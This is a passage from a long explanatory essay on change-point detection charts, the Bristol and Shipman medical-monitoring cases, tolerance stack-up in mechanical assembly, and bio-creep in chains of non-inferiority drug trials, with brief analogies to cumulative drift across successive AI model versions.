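which is the Shiryaev-Roberts recursion with L in place of the likelihood ratio. While nothing has changed, the gambler can't expect to win more than the total staked, which is one dollar per reading. So if the alarm comes when the fortune reaches 1,000 dollars, the average wait for a false alarm must be at least 1,000 readings. The argument doesn't require normal noise, independent readings or a known sigma.

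Shin and colleagues try this on the point margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team, from 2010 to 2018. They define the old state as an average margin of −1 or lower and the new one as an average above +1, and assume only that no margin exceeds 80. They set the detector for at least 1,000 games between false alarms, and it raises an alarm during the 2014–15 season, the first after the star player LeBron James returned.

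The distribution-free guarantee adds some delay even when the distribution is known and the guarantee is unnecessary. To get one false alarm in 500 readings with normal noise and a one-sigma shift, Moustakides and colleagues set the threshold at 81 for V (the cumulative sum) and 280 for R (Shiryaev-Roberts). The guarantee requires 500 for both. After the shift, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio rises by half a unit per reading on average, so the higher threshold adds about 3.6 readings to the cumulative sum's worst-case delay of 8.9, but only 1.2 to Shiryaev-Roberts's 9.8. Shiryaev-Roberts therefore becomes the faster chart, and Shin and colleagues recommend it whenever the guaranteed threshold must be used.

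Detection takes longer when the size of the shift is unknown. The remedy is to average several e-detectors, each designed for a different size, since the average is also a valid e-detector. With ten weighted equally, the one designed for the actual shift may have to reach ten times the threshold before the average reaches it, which takes up to 4.6 more readings for a one-sigma shift. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) explains that the number required depends on the threshold and on the gap between the old and new states. A stricter guarantee limits the probability of ever giving a false alarm, but the delay then grows with the logarithm of the time before the change, so it has no upper bound.

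Confidence sequences offer similar protection for estimates. A confidence sequence gives an interval after each reading, with a stated probability that every interval contains the true value, so people can look at the results as often as they like. These intervals are wider than ordinary ones. With normal readings and a known sigma, an ordinary 95% interval after 100 readings is the average plus or minus 0.20 sigma. A standard 95% confidence sequence, tuned to be as narrow as possible at about 100 readings, gives plus or minus 0.30 sigma at that point and needs about 240 readings to reach 0.20 sigma.

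### A steady trend

The theorems and run lengths above assume that the average jumps once and then stays constant. If the average instead rises by a fixed amount at every step, a chart that compares levels with a fixed target will eventually detect the trend, however slow. The deviation keeps growing, and once it exceeds k, the running total accelerates.

If the chart instead plots the change from each step to the next, every reading has the same expected value, the size of one step. If that step is smaller than k, each reading lowers the total on average, so the total stays near zero while the process moves further and further away, and only chance can cause an alarm.

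The table compares the two for an upward chart with k = 0.5 and h = 4. The level figures ignore noise. The change figures come from Siegmund's formula and assume that each change is tested separately, with a standard deviation of one sigma.

| Rise per step | Levels: step at which the alarm comes | Levels: total rise by then | Changes: average steps to an alarm | Changes: average total rise by then |
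|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 sigma | 14 | 1.4 sigma | 179 | 18 sigma |
| 0.25 sigma | 8 | 2.0 sigma | 77 | 19 sigma |
| 0.4 sigma | 6 | 2.4 sigma | 39 | 16 sigma |

The problem gets worse if people calculate each change by subtracting one noisy level from the next. Each level then enters two neighbouring differences with opposite signs, so its noise cancels when the chart adds them up, which also removes most of the chance alarms. With a step of 0.25 standard deviations of a difference and the same k and h, the chart takes more than 60,000 steps on average to raise an alarm.

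A smaller allowance shrinks the blind spot but can't remove it. With no allowance, an upward chart with h = 4 gives a false alarm about every 27 readings. The level chart doesn't cap the total either. After a delay that varies by chance, it signals that the average has probably moved, but somebody has to act to stop the movement.

### Correlated readings and uncertain baselines

The usual run lengths assume independent readings, but neighbouring readings often resemble each other because they share a batch of material or an inspector. Suppose the correlation between one reading and the next is 0.5 and halves with each further step. The standard deviation of a long sum is then 1.73 times as large as with independent readings. By a rough calculation, this cuts the average interval between false alarms on a standard two-sided cumulative-sum chart from 370 readings to a few dozen.

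The effect on an EWMA chart is easier to calculate exactly. With λ = 0.2 and L = 2.938, when the process has not changed, Z falls outside the limits 0.3% of the time in the long run if the readings are independent and 5.5% of the time if they have a correlation of 0.5.

If people know the correlation, they can design the chart around it. *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (2017) does this for false-alarm intervals from 50 to 10,000 readings, and finds that the cumulative sum is faster than the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure in the worst case for every set of parameters it compares.

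A second assumption is that the target and sigma are known. They are usually estimates from early readings, and any error in them lasts as long as the chart uses them. An average of 25 readings has a standard error of 0.2 sigma. If the target is off by that much, Siegmund's formula gives a false alarm every 164 readings instead of every 370. About one time in 20, the error is more than twice as large, and false alarms then come at least once every 55 readings. With 100 early readings, a target that is off by one standard error still shortens the interval to 287. Setting sigma 10% too low has about the same effect as the 0.2-sigma error in the target, and more than a quarter of estimates from 25 readings are at least that low.

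Re-estimating the baseline later can make the problem worse, either by causing false alarms or by hiding a steady trend. If someone sets a new target from ten readings after each restart, the target is typically off by 0.32 sigma, enough to cause a false alarm about every 84 readings. If the target is instead a rolling average of the previous ten readings, the chart mostly tracks recent changes rather than the level. Under a steady trend, that average lags 5.5 steps behind the newest reading, so a rise of 0.05 sigma per step produces a constant deviation of only 0.275 sigma, which is below k = 0.5 and never accumulates.

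### Bristol and Shipman

In *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003) asked whether such methods would have given earlier warning in two British medical scandals: heart surgery on babies at the Bristol Royal Infirmary, and the murder of more than 200 patients by Harold Shipman, a family doctor. They used a version of Wald's test that allows for how ill each patient was.

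*Debate*, an article on monitoring surgical performance, gives the scores for the cumulative-sum form. If p is a patient's expected probability of death and R is the rise in the odds of death that the chart should detect, the running total, which cannot fall below zero, changes by

log(R / (1 − p + Rp)) if the patient dies

log(1 / (1 − p + Rp)) if the patient survives

With R = 2, a death adds 0.67 if the patient's risk was 2%, and it takes about 34 survivals at the same risk to cancel it. A death adds only 0.29 if the patient's risk was 50%.

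For Bristol, Spiegelhalter and colleagues analysed operations on children under one year old from 1984 to 1995. With reasonable boundaries, the test could have raised an alarm after the publication of the 1991 Cardiac Surgical Register. For Shipman's patients aged 65 and over, the alarm came in 1985 or 1997, depending on the data source and the comparator. They also tested the record of a team of heart surgeons in London and found no significant deviation.

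*Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) begins with the death in January 1986 of the 65th of Harold Shipman's 260 confirmed or probable victims. An alarm at the end of 1985 would have come before her death and 13 years before Shipman's arrest. But Spiegelhalter and Best call this detection only theoretical, because nobody had data on the death rates of individual family doctors at the time. When a team at Imperial College London later compiled such data, it could go back no further than 1993. According to evidence to the Thirlwall Inquiry, a later British inquiry into deaths at a hospital, those data would have given a warning about 18 months before anyone raised concerns.

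By then the excess was already large. According to Plus' *could maths have caught shipman*, Shipman had about ten more deaths a year than expected in the early 1990s, or 1.7 standard deviations of an ordinary doctor's yearly results. By 1998 the excess was nearly 40 a year, or 6.6 standard deviations. An upper limit of three standard deviations would have caught a year at the earlier level only about one time in ten.

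The charts also flagged innocent doctors. Spiegelhalter and Best report that 12 of the 1,009 doctors in the Imperial study crossed the threshold between 1993 and 1999. Shipman was one of them, and the other 11 had many patients in care homes, which probably explained their figures. The summary of *Following Shipman*, the study's published report, gives 33 doctors, so the count probably depends a good deal on the threshold and the adjustments. At the lower rate, a national system would have flagged around 320 of the about 27,000 family doctors in England and Wales over the seven years, and investigators would have had to look into each one.

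## How tolerance stack-up bounds a total deviation

Engineers carry out a tolerance stack-up from the drawing alone, before there is anything to measure, whereas a control chart detects movement after it has happened.

### The gap as a sum

Suppose a machine holds five plates side by side in a slot. Each plate should be 10 mm thick, with a tolerance of 0.1 mm in either direction. The slot is 50.4 mm wide, which we treat as exact for simplicity. If every plate is exactly 10 mm thick, a gap of 0.4 mm remains. If the gap is negative, the plates don't fit.

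Scholz (1995), in *Tolerance Stack Analysis Methods*, a review from Boeing, writes the general case as

A = a(0) + a(1)X(1) + … + a(n)X(n)

where A is the dimension that matters (here the gap) and X(i) is the dimension of part i. The number a(i) is the sensitivity, the amount by which A changes when part i grows by one unit. For the slot, a(0) is 50.4 mm and each plate has a sensitivity of −1, because a thicker plate narrows the gap by the same amount.

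Sensitivities can be far from one. Chase's *Minimum-Cost Tolerance Allocation* analyses a type of clutch used in lawn-mower starters, in which rollers wedge between a hub and a ring. The clutch works only if the rollers touch the ring at an angle within one degree of the design value. An extra thousandth of an inch on the roller radius changes that angle by 0.60 degrees, while the same addition to the hub width changes it by only 0.15 degrees. The roller therefore has a tolerance of 0.4 thousandths of an inch, a tenth of the hub's.

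### The worst-case total

If d(i) is the deviation of part i from its design dimension, the gap deviates from its design value by a(1)d(1) + … + a(n)d(n). No d(i) can be larger than the tolerance T(i), so the total cannot be larger than

worst-case total = |a(1)|T(1) + … + |a(n)|T(n)

For the plates this is 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 mm. The gap could be anything from −0.1 to 0.9 mm, so five plates at their thickest would not fit in the slot, and the design fails.

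If every part is within its tolerance and the worst-case total is within the requirement, every assembly will fit, even if somebody picks the thickest plates on purpose. According to PTC's *Worst-Case Tolerance Analysis*, critical mechanical interfaces and spare parts often require worst-case analysis. Wevolver's *Tolerance Stack Up Analysis Worst Case vs RSS Methods* adds low-volume builds and short stacks of three or four parts to that list.

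The drawback is that the total grows in proportion to the number of parts. Twenty plates with the same tolerance could be off by 2 mm. To keep their total deviation within 0.5 mm, the factory would have to make each plate to within 0.025 mm, which may cost far more than the risk justifies.

### The root-sum-square total

Five plates from an ordinary production run are very unlikely to all be at their thickest. Usually some are thick and some thin, so the deviations partly cancel. The root-sum-square rule accounts for this by treating the deviations as random.

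If the deviations are independent, their variances add, each multiplied by the square of its sensitivity. By convention the tolerance equals three sigma for each part, so sigma is T(i)/3. Three sigma for the whole assembly is then

root-sum-square total = √(a(1)²T(1)² + … + a(n)²T(n)²)

For the plates this is 0.1 × √5, or about 0.22 mm. If the thicknesses follow a bell curve centred on 10 mm, 99.73% of assemblies will have a gap between 0.18 and 0.62 mm. The chance that five plates won't fit is about one in 25 million, so a factory would gain almost nothing by tightening its tolerances to pass the worst-case test.

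Scholz explains the difference using a box whose sides are the individual tolerances. The worst-case total is the distance between opposite corners along the edges, and the root-sum-square total is the length of the diagonal. The two totals are proportionally closer when one side is much longer than the others. In Chase's clutch, where the hub contributes more than half of the worst-case total, the worst-case total is 0.97 degrees and the root-sum-square total is 0.66 degrees.

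The bound also depends on how many failures the designer will accept. For the plates, 95% of assemblies fall within 0.15 mm of the design gap, and all but one in a million fall within 0.36 mm. *A statistical approach for robust tolerance design* (2019) plots such a bound against the confidence level for the misalignment of a frame on an Airbus aircraft. Ten dimensions contribute to the misalignment. Eight of them have scaled, unitless tolerances between 0.09 and 0.25, which add up to 1.35 by the worst-case method and 0.50 by root-sum-square. Very high confidence levels may be overstated, though. Scholz warns that a calculated probability of 99.73% may really be only 98%, because the bell curve is least accurate in its tails.

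A guarantee that covers a percentage of assemblies is useful to a factory that builds 10,000 of them, because the factory can expect about 27 to fall outside the range and can scrap or repair those. Somebody who builds a single assembly gets only a probability that it will be acceptable.

The rule can also fail badly when its assumptions are wrong. Suppose the supplier's plates are spread evenly over the permitted range instead of clustering around 10 mm. Every plate still passes inspection, but about 8% of assemblies now fall outside the 0.22 mm limit, instead of the expected 0.27%. Scholz lists factors for correcting the total in such cases, including 1.73 for an even spread, which gives 0.39 mm, and 1.22 for a triangular distribution.

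### Averages that sit off centre

An off-centre average is a bigger problem than a wider spread because it pushes every assembly in the same direction, whereas deviations from a wider spread can still cancel. Averages shift because tools wear and no machinist can set a process exactly on the design value. A machinist may also shift the average deliberately, aiming for slightly oversized parts because they can be machined down, while undersized parts are scrap.

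Scholz splits each deviation into a mean shift, which stays the same from one assembly to the next, and random variation around the shifted mean. Suppose the mean shift is at most a fraction η of the tolerance. For the part to stay within its limits, the random variation has to fit into what is left, so three sigma is at most (1 − η)T(i). In the worst case all the shifts push the gap the same way, so they add arithmetically. The random parts still combine by squares. The total is

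η × (worst-case total) + (1 − η) × (root-sum-square total)

Scholz credits the method to a 1963 paper by Mansoor. The method becomes the root-sum-square rule when η = 0 and the worst-case rule when η = 1. For the plates with a 20% shift, it gives a limit of 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.224, or about 0.28 mm. At least 99.73% of assemblies will be within this distance of the design gap. The true figure is usually closer to 99.87%, because a shifted bell curve exceeds the limit on only one side.

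If all five averages are 0.02 mm too high and the engineers keep the 0.22 mm limit instead of increasing it to 0.28 mm, 1.9% of assemblies fall outside the limit, about seven times the promised rate.

The two parts of the formula also grow at different speeds. The shifts grow with n, the random part only with √n.

| Number of plates | Worst case | Root-sum-square | Mixed, 20% shift | Share of mixed total due to shifts |
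|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 mm | 0.22 mm | 0.28 mm | 36% |
| 20 | 2.0 mm | 0.45 mm | 0.76 mm | 53% |
| 100 | 10 mm | 1.0 mm | 2.8 mm | 71% |

Beyond 16 plates, the shifts contribute more than the random variation, so in a long series a small bias in one direction matters more than a large random error. The company that allowed 2 points of change per version is an extreme example. Its product moved 18 points over twelve versions because every change went the same way. This exceeded the root-sum-square total of 6.9 points but stayed within the worst-case total of 24 points.

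If each plate comes from a different machine and each machine is off by a random amount, the shifts partly cancel too. For shifts spread evenly between plus and minus 20% of the tolerance, Scholz's approximation puts the total at about 1.25 times the root-sum-square figure, however many parts there are. For 100 plates that is 1.25 mm, instead of 2.8 mm when the shifts all line up. But the machines keep the same settings from one assembly to the next, so if their shifts happen to add up instead of cancelling, a large proportion of assemblies will fail until someone corrects the settings.

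Scholz recommends agreeing on a shift limit, such as 20%, with the people who run the machines. The stack-up shows how much shift the assembly can tolerate, and monitoring can then enforce the limit by warning when a process has reached it. For a process that fills its tolerance, a 20% shift equals 0.75 sigma. A cumulative-sum chart with k = 0.5 and h = 5 detects a shift of that size after about 17 readings on average, compared with about 81 for a Shewhart chart.

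### Deviations with a shared cause

The root-sum-square rule also fails when deviations are correlated. If a mill rolls a sheet slightly too thick, all the plates cut from it will be too thick, and their errors will add up instead of cancelling when the plates are stacked. According to Scholz, correlation commonly arises when an assembly contains several parts from the same process or when heat makes different parts expand together.

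Take n deviations, each with variance σ², and let every pair have correlation r. The variance of their sum contains n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to rσ². It is therefore

nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ² = nσ²(1 + (n − 1)r)

For n = 10 and r = 0.5, the variance of the total is 55σ², so its standard deviation is about 7.4σ, compared with 3.2σ if the deviations were independent. The worst-case sum of ten one-sigma deviations is 10σ, so a correlation of 0.5 removes most of the reduction that comes from independent deviations partly cancelling.

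The next table gives three sigma for stacks of plates with a tolerance of 0.1 mm each.

| Correlation | 5 plates | 10 plates | 100 plates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 mm | 0.32 mm | 1.0 mm |
| 0.1 | 0.26 mm | 0.44 mm | 3.3 mm |
| 0.5 | 0.39 mm | 0.74 mm | 7.1 mm |
| 1 | 0.50 mm | 1.0 mm | 10 mm |

A correlation of 0.1 is hard to notice in a small sample. It adds little to the total in a stack of five but more than triples it in a stack of 100. Each deviation behaves as if it had a common part, with variance rσ², and an individual part. The individual parts average out, but the common part enters the sum n times, so for large n the total grows in proportion to n, as it does with mean shifts.

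This formula applies to deviations that push the total in the same direction. If the slot and the plates are made of the same metal, heat widens the slot as it thickens the plates, and the two effects largely cancel in the gap. Correlation between parts that enter the total with opposite signs can therefore make the root-sum-square rule too cautious. An analyst has to know the correlation to account for it in either case, but the worst-case total holds whatever the correlation is.

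### Inflation factors and the 1.5-sigma shift

Engineers noticed early on that more assemblies failed than the root-sum-square rule predicted. A common remedy is to multiply the rule's total by a fixed inflation factor. The best known is 1.5, which Arthur Bender proposed in 1962. According to Scholz, Bender's main reason was that production operators usually name about two thirds of the true spread when asked what limits they can hold, and multiplying by 1.5 corrects for this.

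With this factor, the total for the five plates is 0.34 mm. Bender (1968) presented it in *Statistical Tolerancing as it Relates to Quality Control and the Designer* as a third method whose results fall between the other two. The paper's subtitle, "6 times 2.5 = 9", seems to refer to six parts with a tolerance of 2.5 each. Their worst-case total is 15. Their root-sum-square total is 6.1, and multiplying that by 1.5 gives about 9.

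*Inertial tolerancing and capability indices in an assembly production* (2010) gives 1.5 to 1.6 as the usual range for the factor that multiplies the root-sum-square total, and notes that an assembly can still miss its requirement. For n equal parts, the worst-case total is √n times the root-sum-square total. With two parts √n is 1.41, so Bender's factor gives a total larger than the worst case, which the actual deviation cannot exceed. With many parts the factor is too small. If all the averages are off by 20% of the tolerance in the same direction, a factor of 1.5 covers the mixed total for at most 12 parts. Scholz quotes Greenwood and Chase, who called this treatment of mean shifts a "Band-Aid".

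The number 1.5 also appears in Six Sigma, the quality programme that Motorola started in the 1980s. Six Sigma requires tolerances of six sigma on either side of the target and assumes that the average may drift by 1.5 sigma. This leaves 4.5 sigma between the average and the nearer limit, so a reading has a 3.4 in a million chance of falling beyond that limit. Without the drift, the defect rate would be about two in a billion.

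Accounts of where the 1.5 came from differ. *Design for Tolerance of Electro-Mechanical Assemblies* (Narahari, Sudarsan and colleagues, 1998) traces it to Bender. Mikel Harry, who worked on the programme at Motorola, recalls on iSixSigma that the engineer Bill Smith believed the typical shift was about that size. According to GIGAcalculator, Smith had observed the shift in Motorola's production. These accounts may all be partly true. For a single part, multiplying a three-sigma tolerance by 1.5 and adding a 1.5-sigma shift to it both give 4.5 sigma, so the two ideas are easy to confuse.

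In a stack they give different totals. If the averages of all five plates are 1.5 sigma too high, the shifts add up to 0.25 mm, and adding the random part brings the total to 0.47 mm, not 0.34 mm. Motorola's "dynamic" method, which Narahari and colleagues describe, treats shifts as extra random variation, so they can cancel in the calculation even if they don't in the factory.

Critics also say the assumed shift lacks evidence. Thomas Pyzdek, in a discussion on the Pyzdek Institute website, calls it an arbitrary "correction factor" and says he has seen no studies showing that it makes forecasts more accurate. GIGAcalculator objects that people apply it to processes Smith never studied, and so report a process with a measured long-term performance of 4.5 sigma as a six-sigma process.

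Stevenson (2009), in *Detecting the process' 1.5 sigma shift*, checked the claim at a vehicle manufacturer, using cumulative-sum charts among other methods. The measured shift depended on the type of process, which counts against using one number for casting, grinding and final assembly. A standard cumulative-sum chart would detect a 1.5-sigma shift in about six readings, so a shift that large should persist only where nobody monitors the process or nobody acts on the result. It is better to base the allowance on the process's own records than to use the same constant for every process.

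### Monte Carlo analysis

When the formulas don't fit, engineers run a simulation. A computer draws a random thickness for each plate from the distribution the engineer has chosen and calculates the gap. It repeats this many thousands of times and counts how often the gap is too small or too large. Narahari and colleagues call this the most popular technique in industry.

Simulation can handle cases in which a fixed sensitivity makes no sense, without any special treatment. Scholz's example is the distance between the centre of a drilled hole and its intended position. If the hole is off by x in one direction and y in the other, the distance is √(x² + y²). This has no slope at the design position to serve as a sensitivity, because an error in any direction increases the distance. If x and y each have a standard deviation of sigma, the average distance is 1.25 sigma even though the drill is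 centred on average.

The precision improves only with the square root of the number of runs. If the true failure rate is 0.27%, 10,000 runs will produce about 27 failures, give or take five. A million runs will produce 2,700, give or take 52. At a failure rate of 3.4 in a million, it would take about 30 million runs to produce 100 failures. That many runs is practical when each one only adds up five plates, but it can be impractical when each is a long engineering calculation.

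Running the simulation more times makes its result more precise but doesn't correct a wrong assumption. If the simulation draws the five plates independently when they come from the same sheet, it will reproduce the error of the root-sum-square rule.

### Dividing a permitted total among the parts

Designers often know how far an assembly may deviate and have to work backwards to how far each part may deviate. Suppose the five plates together may be off by at most 0.3 mm. If every plate gets the same tolerance, the worst-case rule allows each one 0.3/5, or 0.06 mm. The root-sum-square rule allows 0.3/√5, or 0.13 mm, and the mixed rule with a 20% shift allows 0.11 mm.

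Dividing the tolerance equally is rarely the cheapest choice, since some parts cost more to make accurately than others. Chase models the cost of a part as A + B/Tᵏ, where A is a fixed cost and B and k describe how fast the cost rises as the tolerance T shrinks. Under the worst-case rule, the total cost is lowest when a small increase in tolerance would save the same amount on every part, so kB/Tᵏ⁺¹ is equal for all of them. If it were larger for one part, the designer could save money by giving that part more tolerance and another less.

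Chase applies this to a shaft that turns in a housing. Seven dimensions affect the clearance at the end of the shaft, which may deviate by up to 15 thousandths of an inch. The first choice of tolerances adds up to 24.5 thousandths under the worst-case rule, which exceeds the limit, but only 11.1 by root-sum-square, which is within it. Three of the parts come from outside suppliers with fixed tolerances totalling 6.5 thousandths. Under the worst-case rule, these take up 43% of the permitted total and leave 8.5 thousandths for the other four dimensions.

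| Method | Total (thousandths of an inch) | Cost per assembly |
|---|---|---|
| First choice of tolerances | 24.5 worst case, 11.1 root-sum-square | $9.34 |
| Least-cost division, worst case | 15.0 worst case | $11.07 |
| Least-cost division, root-sum-square | 15.0 root-sum-square | $8.06 |

The worst-case guarantee therefore costs $3.01 more per assembly than the statistical one. Most of the tightening is on the two longest dimensions, whose tolerances go from 8 and 6 thousandths to 2.5 each, while those on the two short ones go only from 2 to 1.7. The cost curves are the weakest part of the calculation, because Chase says little work has gone into verifying them and the underlying data are decades old.

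A simpler method is to multiply all the adjustable tolerances by the same number, chosen so that they fill the permitted total. In the clutch, the rollers come from a supplier, so only the other two tolerances can be adjusted. The worst-case rule allows the factory to widen them by 4%. The root-sum-square rule allows 57%, but that would make both looser than the loosest the chosen machining processes produce, so the factory would not save anything by it.

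Chase also calculates which acceptance rate gives the lowest cost per good shaft and housing assembly when that cost includes the rejected ones. The lowest cost is $7.67, reached when only 96% of assemblies are accepted. If the setup costs double, scrap becomes more expensive and the best rate rises to 98%. This reasoning works if a failed assembly costs no more than its materials and labour, and if someone catches it before it reaches a customer.

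### What the method requires

A stack-up needs a common unit, because deviations in different units cannot be added. The plates are all measured in millimetres. In the clutch, the sensitivities convert three lengths into degrees.

The sensitivities must also be right. The clutch passes the worst-case test with a total of 0.97 degrees against a limit of one degree, and the roller contributes 0.24 of that. If the angle were twice as sensitive to the roller as assumed, the total would be 1.21 degrees, and some clutches could fail even though every part was within its tolerance.

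Tolerance stack-up requires a limit on the total. The width of the slot sets that limit for the plates. Nothing comparable sets one for a sequence of AI models, so someone would have to choose it.

Scholz points out that the worst-case rule requires inspecting every part, but a simple pass/fail gauge is enough to confirm that each one is within tolerance. The statistical rules allow sampling, but they require actual measurements to show that the process is stable and centred. A record of passes can't show this, because a hundred plates that all passed could be centred on 10 mm or could all be 0.09 mm too thick. Gauge errors also add to the stack. If the gauge passes plates that are 0.11 mm off, the worst-case total for five plates becomes 0.55 mm.

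Finally, every tolerance has to be measured from the drawing, just as successive versions of a product have to be measured from a fixed point. If a workshop makes each plate by copying the previous one to within 0.1 mm, the first can be 0.1 mm too thick, the second 0.2 mm and the fifth 0.5 mm. The stack of five can then be 1.5 mm too thick, which is three times the worst case for plates made from the drawing.

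## Repeated approvals that each permit a small loss

To get a new drug approved, its maker often has to show only that the drug isn't much worse than an existing one. If the next drug is then compared with this new one, the small permitted losses can add up.

### How a non-inferiority trial works

Once an effective treatment for a serious disease exists, giving some patients a placebo is usually unethical, so researchers compare a new treatment with the existing one in a non-inferiority trial. If the new treatment is safer, cheaper or more convenient, doctors may accept a slightly lower cure rate. The largest loss they would accept is called the non-inferiority margin. The new treatment passes if the confidence interval for the difference in cure rates excludes a loss as large as the margin.

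Fleming (2007), in *Current issues in non-inferiority trials*, gives the example of a standard antibiotic that cures 80% of pneumonia patients. In a trial with 300 patients and a 15-point margin, an equally good new antibiotic has a 90% chance of passing. It can pass even if its cure rate in the trial is 5.9 points lower than the standard drug's. An antibiotic that is truly 10 points worse, which leaves 50% more patients uncured, has an 18% chance of passing. A 10-point margin cuts that chance to 2.5%, but the trial then needs 672 patients.

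By the same arithmetic, an antibiotic whose true cure rate is 5 percentage points below its comparator's passes the 300-patient trial about half the time. If three such drugs were each tested against the one before, all three would pass about one time in eight, and the cure rate would then have fallen from 80% to 65%. The third drug would pass only about one time in 40 if it were tested against the original. This gradual decline through repeated approvals is called bio-creep.

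A careful margin also depends on how effective the comparator is. Fleming gives the example of a trial of the blood thinner bivalirudin in patients having a blocked heart artery opened. In earlier trials, patients who didn't get the standard drug had 1.82 times the odds of death, a heart attack or an urgent repeat procedure (confidence interval 1.40 to 2.32). Fleming takes the cautious end of that interval, 1.40, and allows the new drug to lose half of that benefit on a logarithmic scale, which gives a margin of 1.19. Patients on bivalirudin had 1.09 times the odds of those on the standard drug, but bivalirudin failed the test because the confidence interval reached 1.32, which is above the margin.

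Requiring a new drug to keep at least half of its predecessor's benefit limits the loss from one approval but not the total loss from a series of approvals. If each drug keeps exactly half, the third successor has an eighth of the original drug's benefit.

### Simulated chains of trials

Everson-Stewart and Emerson simulated chains of 11 trials in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (2010) to find out how often this would happen. The first trial compared a good drug with a placebo, and patients on the placebo had the bad outcome at 1.5 times the rate of those on the drug. Each of the next ten drugs had to keep at least half of the current standard's benefit. A drug that passed became the new standard if its estimated benefit was higher than the old standard's. A drug counted as ineffective if the rate of bad outcomes on placebo was 1.10 times the rate on the drug or less.

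The usual analysis assumes that the comparator still works as well as it did in its own trials. This constancy assumption can easily fail. Fleming gives the example of the antibiotic vancomycin, which does little against resistant bacteria. A useless new antibiotic would look just as good in patients with such bacteria. Everson-Stewart and Emerson modelled the problem by varying the share of patients who could benefit from any of the drugs.

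The table gives the percentage of chains that approved at least one ineffective drug. Each trial had 100 outcome events, and each setting had 1,000 chains. "Slightly weaker" drugs average a ratio of 1.36 and vary little, and "much weaker" ones average 1.17 and vary more.

| What changes along the chain | New drugs slightly weaker | New drugs much weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 6.0% |
| Share of patients who can benefit varies at random | 0% | 13.3% |
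| Share falls steadily from 95% to 45% | 0% | 16.3% |
| Share falls, and new drugs are weaker than the current standard rather than the first drug | 23.3% | 23.3% |

Everson-Stewart and Emerson conclude that bio-creep is rare unless the constancy assumption fails. The last row suggests that it may also depend on whether each new drug inherits the weaknesses of the one before it. In the first three rows, every new drug comes from the same pool, so there is no inheritance. In the last row there is, and the rate for slightly weaker drugs rises from zero to nearly one chain in four. Software versions usually build on their predecessors, so the last row is probably the better guide to them, although the study tested inheritance only together with a falling share of patients who could benefit.

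Larger trials helped much less when the comparator's effect was fading. With 500 events per trial instead of 100, the 6.0% in the first row fell to 1.0%, but the 16.3% in the third fell only to 10.2%. Ignoring the uncertainty in the comparator's estimated benefit raised the 23.3% for slightly weaker drugs to 44.0%.

Errors in the first trial also carried over into every later comparison. In one setting, an ineffective drug was approved in 19 of the 1,000 chains, typically around the ninth trial. The first trial's estimate of the original drug's ratio averaged about 1.93 in those chains and 1.74 in the others, while the true value was about 1.5.

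*A simulation study evaluating bio-creep risk in serial non-inferiority clinical trials* (2015) is less reassuring, concluding that the risk may be great even when the comparator's effect is constant. The disagreement is partly over what counts as a failure. The 2015 study counts any approved drug that keeps too little of its comparator's benefit, because a meaningfully weaker antibiotic for pneumonia does harm even if it beats a placebo. In one of Everson-Stewart and Emerson's settings, only 0.6% of chains approved an ineffective drug, but about 5% of approved drugs kept less than half of the first drug's benefit.

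The two studies also differ on how much the choice of comparator matters. The 2015 study lists this choice among the causes of bio-creep and recommends always using the best available treatment. Everson-Stewart and Emerson found that picking the comparator most likely to let a useless drug through made almost no difference, because nobody running a trial knows which earlier estimates are too high.

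### What real trials show

Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, looked at non-inferiority trials registered between 2000 and 2007 and obtained results for 63 of the 74 completed ones. On average, the new treatments did better than their comparators, so they concluded that a general decline was "not imminent". An average over all of medicine could still hide a decline in one field, and the study didn't follow any single chain of approvals.

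The same group later tested how much protection the margins provide. In *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, Gladstone and Vach (2014) simulated each of 174 trials 10,000 times with its real size and margin. When they assumed that 69% of the new treatments were truly worse than their comparators, an average of 52% of those that passed were still worse. When they assumed that half were worse, the figure was 36%. Margins were strictest in cancer research and loosest in psychiatry and diabetes.

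Both findings can be true. Gladstone and Vach cite two surveys in which new treatments were, on average, about as good as their comparators, so standards may have held up mainly because companies submitted decent drugs. Loose margins do little harm then. A series of AI models whose developers deliberately widen discretion would not have this protection, because most of the changes would go in one direction.

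Members of the US Congress, worried about bio-creep, asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to examine the drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). GAO published its report, *New Drug Approval*, in 2010. FDA Law Blog's *GAO Issues Report on Non-Inferiority Studies* (2010) said the auditors had found no evidence of bio-creep, and Psychiatric News' *FDA Reviews Use of Controversial Clinical Trials Design* reported that the auditors thought the FDA had minimised the potential for it.

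Fleming is more worried, particularly about antibiotics. Generations of non-inferiority trials had led the FDA to approve more than a dozen antibiotics for each of three common conditions: middle-ear infections, sinusitis and flare-ups of chronic bronchitis. Fleming argues that many of these drugs may offer patients no real benefit, but doesn't measure a decline in any of them.

Antifungal drugs for feverish patients with few white blood cells came close to being a clear case of this kind of loss. The first drug was approved in the 1970s on trials with fewer than 100 patients. A second matched it, with both succeeding in 49% of patients. The third, voriconazole, then succeeded in 23.7% of patients against 30.1% for the second, and the confidence interval for the difference ran from 12 points worse to 0.1 points worse. The trial therefore showed that voriconazole was worse, yet it would have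 passed if the allowed margin had been 15 points. The FDA's advisers found the evidence inadequate in 2001. The second drug's own success rate had dropped from 49% to 30% between trials that defined persistent fever differently, so even a complete record of results would not have shown clearly how much the treatments' effectiveness had changed.

### When a poor trial makes approval easier

*Through the looking glass* points out that a non-inferiority trial may succeed even if it can't tell a good treatment from a bad one, because finding no difference counts as success. The same defect usually makes a trial fail if its aim is to show that the new treatment is better.

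Trials often understate a loss because some patients don't stick to their assigned treatment. In a trial of lower doses for rheumatoid arthritis, 37% of the patients assigned to cut their dose stayed on the full dose. If a fraction c of patients in each group switches to the other group's treatment, the difference between the groups shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2c. A true loss of 10 points then looks like 8 points if 10% switch and 4 points if 30% do.

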